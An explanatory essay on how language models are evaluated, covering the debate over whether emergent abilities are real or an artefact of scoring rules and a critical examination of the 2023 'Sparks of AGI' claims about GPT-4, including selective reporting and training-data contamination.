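A penalised score also combines a model's ability to answer correctly with its ability to judge whether its answers are likely to be right. *I-CALM* (2026) separates the two by prompting for a best guess after each refusal. Suppose two models each answer 40 questions out of 100, get 36 right and decline the other 60. They have the same score whatever the penalty for wrong answers. If the first then gets 3 of its 60 guesses right and the second gets 30, the first was right to decline nearly every time, while the second could answer many more questions correctly than its score suggested.

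## Emergent abilities and the choice of score

The choice of scoring rule also affects how ability seems to grow from one model to the next. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it.

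One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters, or weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion. At those sizes, both families did far better.

The definition combines three claims: that the score jumps, that nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models, and that the smaller models lacked the ability. Any of these can be true without the others. A jump can be predictable, as when water freezes abruptly at a known temperature. A smooth curve can be unpredictable if it bends in an unexpected place. And a model can have part of an ability but still score zero if the scoring rule gives no partial credit.

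Results on a test called Word in Context show why prediction matters. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later did better than guessing with 540 billion parameters.

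### A jump from steady improvement

In April 2023, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve steadily and that the scoring rule produces many of the jumps.

Suppose the right answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. Exact match requires all L tokens to be right, so the model succeeds with probability q^L. For a five-token answer, the score is 0.03 when q is 0.5, 0.33 when q is 0.8 and 0.77 when q is 0.95.

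Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through the loss per token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. In a family of similar models, the loss usually falls smoothly as the models grow. Since q = exp(−loss), the exact-match score is exp(−L × loss). The table shows an invented family in which the loss halves each time the model gets ten times larger.

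| Parameters | Loss per token | q | Exact match, five tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.2 |

The exact-match score rises over several rows, so a graph of all six models looks steep but not sudden. An evaluator who had only the models with 10 million, 100 million and 100 billion parameters would see scores of 0.03%, 2% and 61%, and would probably call it a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues count this shortage of large models as one cause of apparent emergence. Small tests are another, since 100 questions are too few to measure a success rate of 0.03%.

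The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes accuracy on three-digit addition from earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. These figures can't show how abrupt the rise was, because there is no result between 13 and 175 billion.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. A model that misreads a sum is likely to get several digits wrong at once. If q is 0.8 and the errors always occur together, a five-token answer is right 80% of the time instead of 33%, and the curve is much less steep.

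Jumps in multiple-choice scores need a different explanation, because the answers are often only one token long. The usual rule gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. With two options, the score goes from 0 to 1 when the right one's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. But the average score jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

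### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways, starting with GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to get the right answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

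They also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under either exact match or the usual multiple-choice score. This figure alone proves little, because it depends on how often the tasks use those two measures. As a more direct check, they took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and rescored its results with the Brier score, and the jump disappeared.

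In the last test, they deliberately produced jumps in small networks that process images, a field in which they knew of no reports of emergence. A network that recognises handwritten digits gets steadily better as it grows. When they gave credit only for recognising every digit in a group, an "emergent" ability appeared. With groups of ten, for example, a network that is right on 80% of digits would score 11%, and one that is right on 98% would score 82%. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps in language models.

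Berti and colleagues object to another part of the BIG-Bench analysis, which used an "emergence score". This is the difference between the best and worst results in a model family, divided by the median step from one model to the next. They say that Schaeffer and colleagues were too strict in requiring an emergence score above 100. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks like a jump but has an emergence score of only 85/10 = 8.5. The example is not very persuasive, because the results double twice before the jump instead of staying flat. Its emergence score is also below the range of 20 to 100 that Berti and colleagues would themselves accept as possible emergence.

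Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously concludes that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, and it explicitly does not deny that language models can have others.

### Does partial credit remove the jump?

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. They scored the answers to three written-answer tasks with several measures that give partial credit, and the jump remained under all of them. They concluded that exact-match scoring did not fully explain the jump.

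Schaeffer and colleagues point out that two of those measures, BLEU and ROUGE, can also make steady improvement look like a sharp rise. BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that an answer shares with a reference, then combines the four results by a kind of multiplication, so the total is zero if any of them is zero. The three-word answer "hello there general" scores zero even when the reference is identical, because it contains no run of four words. The 2022 test is therefore weaker than it looked, but it also used BLEURT, in which a trained model rates how close an answer is to the reference, and their criticism doesn't cover BLEURT.

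Token edit distance can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how far a numerical answer is from the right one. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 is only one token away but wrong by 7,000. An answer of 10000 when the right answer is 9999 is wrong by only 1, but every digit is different.

Edit distance is a reasonable way to look for partial mastery of addition, and a poor way to measure how useful the answers are. Someone who needs the sum can't use 2724. But a model that gets 2724 by ordinary column addition has added the last three columns correctly, including two carries, and gone wrong only on 4 + 5. An answer of 9700 is much closer in value to the correct sum but shows less of the method.

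Berti and colleagues also object that the graph showing small models scoring above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They are right that exact-match accuracy still rises a great deal between the smaller and the largest models, whichever axis is used. But the graph does show that the smaller models scored above zero, which is evidence about whether they had any of the ability.

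Wei and colleagues had found something similar. On all six tasks they examined, the loss on the right answers improved even among models that scored no better than chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the right and wrong options both became more probable on average, which Wei and colleagues attribute to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages moved apart only at the model size where accuracy rose. For those tasks, the falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the smaller models could tell right answers from wrong ones.

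### One success in 100,000 attempts

Keeping the exact-match rule and making far more attempts tests more directly whether small models fail completely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, October 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two are right or it reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success probability is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts.

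"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" describes two series of models trained at sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size. One of the tasks was to name a film from a row of emoji, which earlier researchers had cited as an example of emergence.

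The estimates are too high on average when the method stops at the first success. A model with a true success probability of 1% would get an average estimate of 4.7%, because an early lucky success produces a very high estimate. Waiting for two successes reduces the average to 1.9%. The bias affects the size of the estimates but not the finding that the success rates are above zero.

If the loss falls smoothly with size, the q^L argument predicts that the success probability for a model with N parameters is:

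p = exp(−c × N^(−α))

The constants c and α depend on the task. Suppose that α is 0.5 and a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. The formula then predicts success rates of 2.6% at 1 billion parameters, 32% at 10 billion and 69% at 100 billion. An ordinary test would detect no ability at the smallest size and a striking ability at the largest, although the same formula describes all four sizes.

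Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter ones.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing programs, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

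The paper's summary gives only the best of these, 0.05%. All four predictions are useful, but they are for a model only 1.6 times as large as the largest one used to make them.

Success was harder to predict on eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rose smoothly but increasingly outpaced the formula, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve is unclear.

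Hu and colleagues also show that the need to get several steps right can't explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula with its own α, the easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the slowest one limits the whole answer, so progress slows compared with the formula. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that works poorly in small models takes over in larger ones. This explanation fits the curves, but they describe their test of it as superficial.

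A tiny success rate can be evidence of a slight ability. Suppose a model gets five-digit answers right once in 1,000 attempts. Random digits would be right once in 100,000, so the model does 100 times better than chance. But if its errors are independent, it gets each digit right only about 25% of the time (0.001^(1/5)), compared with 10% by guessing. On the film task, a model that ignored the emoji and named popular films would sometimes be right, and Hu and colleagues had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as "It". They don't use PassUntil on multiple-choice questions, because guessing would hide small improvements.

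### Thresholds in training loss

Model size is a crude guide to what a model has learned. Wei and colleagues noted that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaced size with pre-training loss, the average loss on the general text from which a model first learns.

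"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss (a measure of error in predicting text) performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school and professional examinations and mathematical word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

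To check whether the scoring rule caused this threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two examination tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, by the probability the models gave the right option. This probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about the same level. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75. A model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets the same score, since 0.75^2 + 3 × 0.25^2 = 0.75. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding right ones.

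This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, because LaMDA's smooth improvement on the Brier score might also have come partly from less extreme probabilities. An evaluator would have to compare the scores with those of a uniform guess to find out.

Du and colleagues describe scores that rise gradually past the threshold, which supports a threshold more than a jump. The threshold helps with prediction only once some model has crossed it, and its value applies only to models that were trained on similar text and split it into tokens the same way. Berti and colleagues cite later work in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on other tasks.

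It is less clear what the models could do before the threshold. A multiple-choice test requires a model to know the answer and to pick it from a list in the expected format. If the format is the obstacle, a model may know many of the answers and still score 25%. Du and colleagues used continuous scores only on the two multiple-choice tests, so their results don't rule this out. On the word problems, where guessing almost never works, massive sampling might have found successes before the threshold.

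### Identical training, different results

Most graphs of emergence show one training run at each model size. But training also involves chance, because a random seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in February 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training with many different seeds.

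In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

Suppose, for example, that a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores 5%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises steadily, by 17 points from each size to the next. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5% and 90%. There is a 57% chance that these scores jump from 5% to 90% once and stay there, which looks like emergence. A second researcher using different seeds could easily find the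 jump at a different size.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two groups. They used a continuous score instead, taking the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaging it over the test, and still found two groups. They also found two groups in a grammar task, where most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule for forming English questions and some learned a rule that was always wrong on the test.

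Training a large model 80 times would be too expensive, so they imitated this for MMLU. They replaced the last layers of two existing Qwen models with random numbers and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model always reached about 25% or better. The loss on MMLU also fell into separate groups, although the loss on the training text did not. Much of this split concerns the answer format, because guessing would score 25% and the lower group mostly failed to give a valid option.

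These results support the view that jumps between individual models are real, since they also appear under a continuous score. They also suggest that researchers could predict how likely training is to succeed at a given size, even if they can't predict what a particular model will do. There seems to be a minimum size, since no addition model with fewer than three layers generalised well. Above that minimum, successful runs appeared quite suddenly, at sizes where most runs still failed.

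A 50% success rate across training runs can mean that half the models nearly always succeed and the other half nearly always fail, rather than that each model succeeds half the time. If an evaluator has a model from the failing half, sampling it thousands of times won't show what another run of the same size would have learned. The evidence comes from small models, however, and nobody in this debate has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to see whether the same thing happens.

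### Many models, and what happens inside them

The 2026 revision of Berti and colleagues' survey adds two studies that seem to disagree. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores changed continuously with model size, and on some tests eventually fell. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, they began to learn them. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss.

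The two findings are compatible. Sun and Wang combined results from models with different designs and training data. If scores jump at a different size in each model family, the average across families can be smooth, as it was across seeds in the example above. Their study is good evidence that these abilities don't appear at the same size in every model, but weak evidence against a jump in any one family.

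Berti and colleagues also give considerable weight to an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) that no graph of scores can settle whether an ability is emergent. They say that in physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. Temperature and pressure, for example, describe a gas without tracking its molecules. For a language model, the evidence would be an internal mechanism that explains the ability and that changes the behaviour when altered. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) similarly argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds overlook what emergence is.

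This changes the definition, so it can't show whether Wei and colleagues were right about jumps in scores, but it can help decide whether a model had the ability before its score rose. In the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the general method formed first, and the score rose only when memorised answers stopped interfering with it. Researchers have looked for such mechanisms behind only a few of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, so for most of them nobody knows whether the score jumped because the mechanism formed or because something stopped blocking it.

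## What a claim of "sparks" of intelligence asserts

Graphs of emergent abilities compare many models by their scores. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), published by Microsoft researchers in March 2023, makes a larger claim about a single model, mostly without scores. It argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, showed early signs of general intelligence. According to *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a This American Life radio episode about the research, the 14 authors had tried out an unfinished version of the model from the previous autumn. Microsoft had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI.

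Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people can do. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement that lists the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience. They reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, with results close to human level.

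### Why the researchers set benchmarks aside

Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, gave his reasons in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). One was that GPT-4's training data might have included the test questions. The makers of BIG-Bench, for example, had hidden a code in its files to detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Bubeck concluded that the training data included all of BIG-Bench, though the code could have come from other text that quoted it. He also thought that the usual tests were too easy for GPT-4, and that an answer key is a poor way to score something like a film review, because a review that differs from the reference may be better.

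Another flaw of tests designed for people was that they assumed abilities GPT-4 lacked. On mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, GPT-4 outscored every human user of the website that offered them. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember work from one day to the next, but GPT-4 began every session with no memory of the previous one.

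The researchers made up questions they didn't expect to find online and judged the answers by reading them. They acknowledged that this method was subjective and informal. It made copied answers less likely, but it produced few pass rates.

### The unicorn, the eggs and the cat

Bubeck asked a text-only version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific documents. It wrote code that produced a crude animal with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that it had memorised a unicorn from the internet, so the researchers deleted the horn from the code and turned the animal to face the other way. When they asked a new session of GPT-4 to add a horn, it put the horn on the head.

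In another test, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The older ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and added the laptop, the bottle and the nail in that order.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also describes giving GPT-4 a version of a well-known psychology test. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would still expect to find the cat in the basket. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would not think anything.

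The paper shows three unicorns, which the researchers requested at intervals over about a month while OpenAI was still improving the model. Since each came from a different stage of development, they don't give a pass rate for any one version. For the eggs, Bubeck quotes a single answer from each model. He doesn't mention in either interview how many other attempts the researchers made at these tasks.

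His account suggests that the model drew the first unicorn on the first request, so hidden retries may not be the main concern. Hidden tasks are a bigger one. Before the unicorn, the researchers had tried mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, and each time Bubeck wondered whether the answer was already online. The unicorn became famous because it was the result that impressed him most.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

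The researchers also looked for failures and described many. GPT-4 made mistakes in arithmetic problems such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 when it had to answer at once. When the researchers prompted it to write out the intermediate steps, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200.

GPT-4 did badly at problems that require trying several options before answering. Bubeck's favourite example asks the model to change one digit in a piece of arithmetic so that the total changes in a given way. For instance, 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 is 588. Raising the total to 602 takes another 14, which is two more sevens, so the 3 has to become a 5. GPT-4 tended to pick a digit more or less at random, then gave a justification that contained further mistakes.

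The model also had trouble with unfamiliar tools. When given programming functions that did the reverse of the usual ones, it used them as if they worked normally. It placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport, and according to This American Life it was terrible at noughts and crosses. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, called it "both smarter and dumber than any person you have ever met".

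Millière and Rathkopf's criterion gives fairly good grounds for excusing the arithmetic errors, because most of them disappeared when the model could write down its working. The planning failures are more damaging to the claim of "sparks" because planning is one of the abilities in the 1994 definition of intelligence. They can't be dismissed as merely preventing the model from showing its intelligence.

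### Four meanings of "spark"

People who agree that GPT-4 showed a spark of intelligence may be making quite different claims.

| What "a spark" might mean | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 can produce an answer like this | One genuine transcript | Signs that someone edited or invented the transcript |
| GPT-4 has the ability but shows it unevenly | It beats the chance baseline on new variants of the task, and fails less often when the evaluator removes some unrelated obstacle | Its successes disappear on questions that it can't have seen |
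| The ability is at an early stage and will become reliable | Later models of the same kind solve the same tasks more consistently | Later models make no progress, or succeed only by a different method |
| Partial success in so many fields is itself a sign of general intelligence | It does well on tasks that someone chose in advance from many fields, and learning in one field helps in others | Its successes come from separate tricks, each learned from heavy training in one field |

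Almost nobody disputes that GPT-4 can produce such answers. This is a very weak claim, since even UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, could produce code that draws a unicorn.

Bubeck and colleagues meant more than this. They argued from the range of the model's abilities, listing many fields, and the word "early" suggests a forecast. It was a cautious one, since they also discussed the possible need for a new approach that goes beyond predicting the next word.

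The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether a calculator, or the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. His question is a reasonable objection to the forecast, which had no deadline and no list of tasks for judging it. It is weaker against the argument from range, because a calculator does only one kind of task.

Bubeck described another experiment that supports the argument from range more directly. His group trained one network on systems of linear equations with three variables, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Only the second could solve systems with four or five variables. He thinks varied text forces a network to develop general-purpose components that it can combine. If so, learning in one field helps in another. But he gave no scores in the interview, and the experiment didn't involve GPT-4.

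### From selected successes to general intelligence

Nobody thinks that drawing a unicorn amounts to general intelligence. The case for GPT-4 depends on a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4 gave good answers to tasks in many different fields.
2. Some of the tasks were new, so it can't have copied the answers.
3. Luck is very unlikely to produce such a good answer to a new task.
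4. GPT-4 therefore has the abilities that those tasks require.
5. Together, those abilities cover most of what people mean by intelligence.
6. GPT-4 therefore has a form of general intelligence, though an incomplete one.

The researchers' own results limit step 5. They found that GPT-4 was bad at planning, and Bubeck said that it couldn't easily learn new concepts after its training. Planning and learning are central to the 1994 definition, so the remaining claim is about reasoning, problem-solving, abstract thinking and understanding.

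Critics mostly attacked the earlier steps, or the move from particular tasks to general abilities.

### How much is one unicorn worth?

How strongly a published success supports a claim depends on how many attempts were made to get it. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of this support. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim was true before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

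Suppose a model with some ability to turn a concept into a drawing produces a recognisable unicorn in 30% of attempts, and a model without the ability does so by luck in 0.1%. If the researchers made one attempt and it worked, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.001 = 300. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 that the model had the ability should now put the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

If the researchers made n attempts and published only a successful one, readers learn only that at least one attempt worked. The ratio is then:

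(1 − 0.7^n) / (1 − 0.999^n)

| Attempts made | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 75% |
| 10 | 98 | 49% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2% |

A drawing that would be convincing evidence after one attempt is almost no evidence after 1,000. The calculation also applies if the researchers tried 100 tasks once each and published the most impressive result.

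The best defence of Bubeck and colleagues is that guessing hardly ever succeeds at tasks like theirs. Suppose a model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, but guessing would succeed once in a million. At least one success in 100 attempts then has a likelihood ratio of about 6,300 (0.634 divided by 0.0001), which is much stronger evidence than the single unicorn in the table. So a rare success can be excellent evidence that a model is doing something better than guessing, even when nobody knows exactly how many attempts there were. But the model in this example still fails 99% of the time, and the evidence gives no reason to expect fewer failures.

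How far this defence helps depends on the task. Five kinds of object can be stacked in only 120 orders, so a random order would match GPT-4's answer about once in 120 attempts. Luck is a poor explanation because GPT-4 also arranged the eggs in a square. For the cat, there were only two places to choose from, so a guess would be right half the time. The unicorn is the hardest of the three to produce by luck, because the code has to put many shapes in suitable places.

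### Was the answer in the training data?

A successful drawing could come from memorisation, as well as from luck or competence. A model that has memorised a drawing may reproduce it as often as a competent model would draw a new one. If so, the likelihood ratio between memorisation and competence is about 1.

GPT-4 did rely on old material in at least one field. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes a test of the model on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of the problems added later. Someone who saw only the results on the older problems would have badly overestimated its ability to solve new ones.

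Bubeck and colleagues shared this worry, so they looked for new tasks. Bubeck was confident that there were no TikZ unicorns online, and said that further experiments had confirmed it. But there could still have been a TikZ horse online, and the model would only have needed to add a triangle for the horn. One could reply that knowing to add the triangle, and where, is a modest form of the ability in question.

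The test with the missing horn is better evidence than the original drawing. A model copying a memorised unicorn would probably put the horn where it had been before, which was the wrong end once the animal was reversed. Suppose a competent model puts the horn on the reversed animal's head 80% of the time and a copying model does so 10% of the time. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise an even chance of competence to 89%. The test is close to Harding and Sharadin's test for a genuine attempt. Even a few dozen such changes, with all the results published, would have given readers much better evidence than another striking picture.

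Outsiders couldn't do this themselves, because they had no access to the version that Microsoft had tested, and OpenAI didn't disclose the training data of the version it released. Marcus wrote that the paper's main claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". He added that, according to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, so a question might stop being new as soon as a researcher had asked it. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) also warned that it is virtually impossible to check the training data of such closed models, and that this affects claims about their "intelligence".

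Readers therefore had to trust researchers at a company with a large stake in OpenAI to describe accurately what GPT-4 did and to judge which results were worth publishing. None of this shows that the claim was false.

### Brooks on performance and competence

In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, a blog post from the same month, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a reason to doubt the conclusion even if every example was new and GPT-4 got each one right at the first attempt. When a person does one task well, we can make a good guess about what else they can do. Brooks argues that such guesses fail for machines, because a program may do one thing very well and have a much narrower range of ability than any person who could do it.

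Brooks had asked ChatGPT how to make a Mac with one of Apple's new M1 chips run instructions that his own software had just written. It gave a fluent explanation that mentioned the M1 but was correct only for Macs with the older kind of chip. A human expert who could explain the old method that well would probably know that it no longer worked, or at least be unsure. Brooks also quotes an exchange in which someone told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car because "it" was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it was the table.

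These examples involve ChatGPT, not the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested. They are also selected, like the unicorn. A published failure from an unknown number of attempts shows that a model isn't perfectly reliable, but not how often it fails.

The guess that Brooks describes can also be wrong about people. Ronen Eldan, who co-wrote the paper, told This American Life that he and his wife, a psychologist, once met a mathematician while walking in Tel Aviv. When the man described his research, she replied that he was basically looking at "the Johnson graph", a phrase she had picked up from her husband. She was exactly right, and the man took her for a mathematician. Eldan had expected GPT-4's successes to be of this kind. He changed his mind only after many days of discussing advanced mathematics with it, which would have given a bluffer many chances to slip up.

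Bubeck partly agreed with Brooks. He made the same point in his remark about the Amazon interviews, and he told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad problems and still make elementary mistakes in addition, so its intelligence was clearly not human-like. His best reply is that the researchers tested the model in many fields and found successes in most of them, rather than inferring a wide range of abilities from a single performance.

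But they still had to generalise within each field. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the tasks in each of ten fields, and researchers try ten tasks per field. The chance of at least one success in a given field is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so they would expect to have an example from about nine of the ten fields. With a model that could solve 90% of the tasks, they would have examples from all ten, so a paper that showed one success per field would look almost the same for both models. The argument from range therefore depends on the success rate in each field, which readers can't work out from a collection of examples.

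Brooks also argues from history, listing many earlier developments that people took as signs that human-level AI was close, including the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing Watson. In the calculation above, this history is a reason to start with lower odds. At starting odds of 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 300 gives a probability of only 23%. Brooks admits that he might just be "pattern matching" himself, and that his scepticism about earlier excitement could mislead him this time.

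### Looking back from late 2026

Models now routinely draw with code. *MacBook SVG Benchmark* (2026), which the software company Playcode updated in November, compares 40 models on drawing a laptop in SVG, another language for images. Playcode kept the first answer in each run and ranked the drawings by eye. Every model passed the control task, which was to draw a pelican. The comparison is informal, but it avoids the problem of hidden retries.

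The unicorn is a weaker test now than it was in 2023, because the paper made it famous and later models may have trained on other people's attempts. In *Unicorn-Test*, the software developer brsolo tried the original prompt on various downloadable models. He says that it is not a good test, but that it might still be better than the alternatives because it is too silly for anyone to train a model for it on purpose.

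Proving theorems that people don't already know how to prove is a more demanding test. In 2023, Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not do this, and that a system that did would unambiguously demonstrate new knowledge. He thought this was plausible but wasn't sure it would happen.

The question was still open in December 2024. In the Simons Institute's *Sparks versus embers* (2024), Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, and Tom McCoy of Yale debated whether the current way of scaling up language models was enough to produce the new proof techniques that major conjectures require. By July 2026, the discussion had moved on to recent AI-generated proofs. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2026), recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians, three mathematicians considered what these proofs demonstrate and what their field would gain and lose.

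Such proofs strongly support the forecast that the abilities glimpsed in GPT-4 would grow. They count against an AI researcher's claim on This American Life in 2023 that next-word prediction would reach a limit, perhaps not far above GPT-4. They are harder to reconcile with Brooks's 2023 claim that such models would never produce original work, however large they became, and that any originality would come from "some other sort of engine" attached to them. Later developers did add things to next-word prediction, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and long written reasoning. Brooks could call these the other engine, and Bubeck and colleagues could say that they had raised the possibility of a new approach themselves. The forecast about ability came true, but it is less clear that later models improved by the same method.

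A correct forecast also doesn't show that GPT-4 was already competent in 2023. In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew a plane about 220 metres, and in 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Blériot's flight showed that people had been right to take the early planes seriously, but not that the 1906 plane could have crossed the Channel. Similarly, a proof by a model from 2026 is evidence about that model and the direction of progress. Evidence that GPT-4 had an ability has to come from GPT-4. The arithmetic results are evidence of this kind, because the same model went from frequent errors to 90% or 100% accuracy when it wrote out the steps. The researchers reported no such improvement for planning.

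The forecast that abilities would become reliable has been less accurate than the forecast that they would grow. Even the leading models in Humanity's First Exam failed some easy prompts in ways that would be surprising in a person. Like GPT-4, they do advanced mathematics but also make elementary mistakes, though much less often.

### Whether an uneven model can already have general intelligence

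Bubeck argued in 2023 that a system can be generally intelligent even if its performance is uneven. He pointed out that humans don't meet the standard some people set for general intelligence, which is to cope with any environment and to do so in the best possible way. A small change in our surroundings can confuse us for a week, and we constantly make bad decisions. If people count as generally intelligent, he reasoned, the definition can't require perfect reliability.

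This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show how much unevenness the definition allows. Bubeck accepted that GPT-4 was only "lowercase" AGI. He thought it would need memory from one session to the next and the ability to learn new concepts to count as AGI in capitals. GPT-4 lacked both abilities entirely, so these conditions don't address how reliable its existing abilities had to be.

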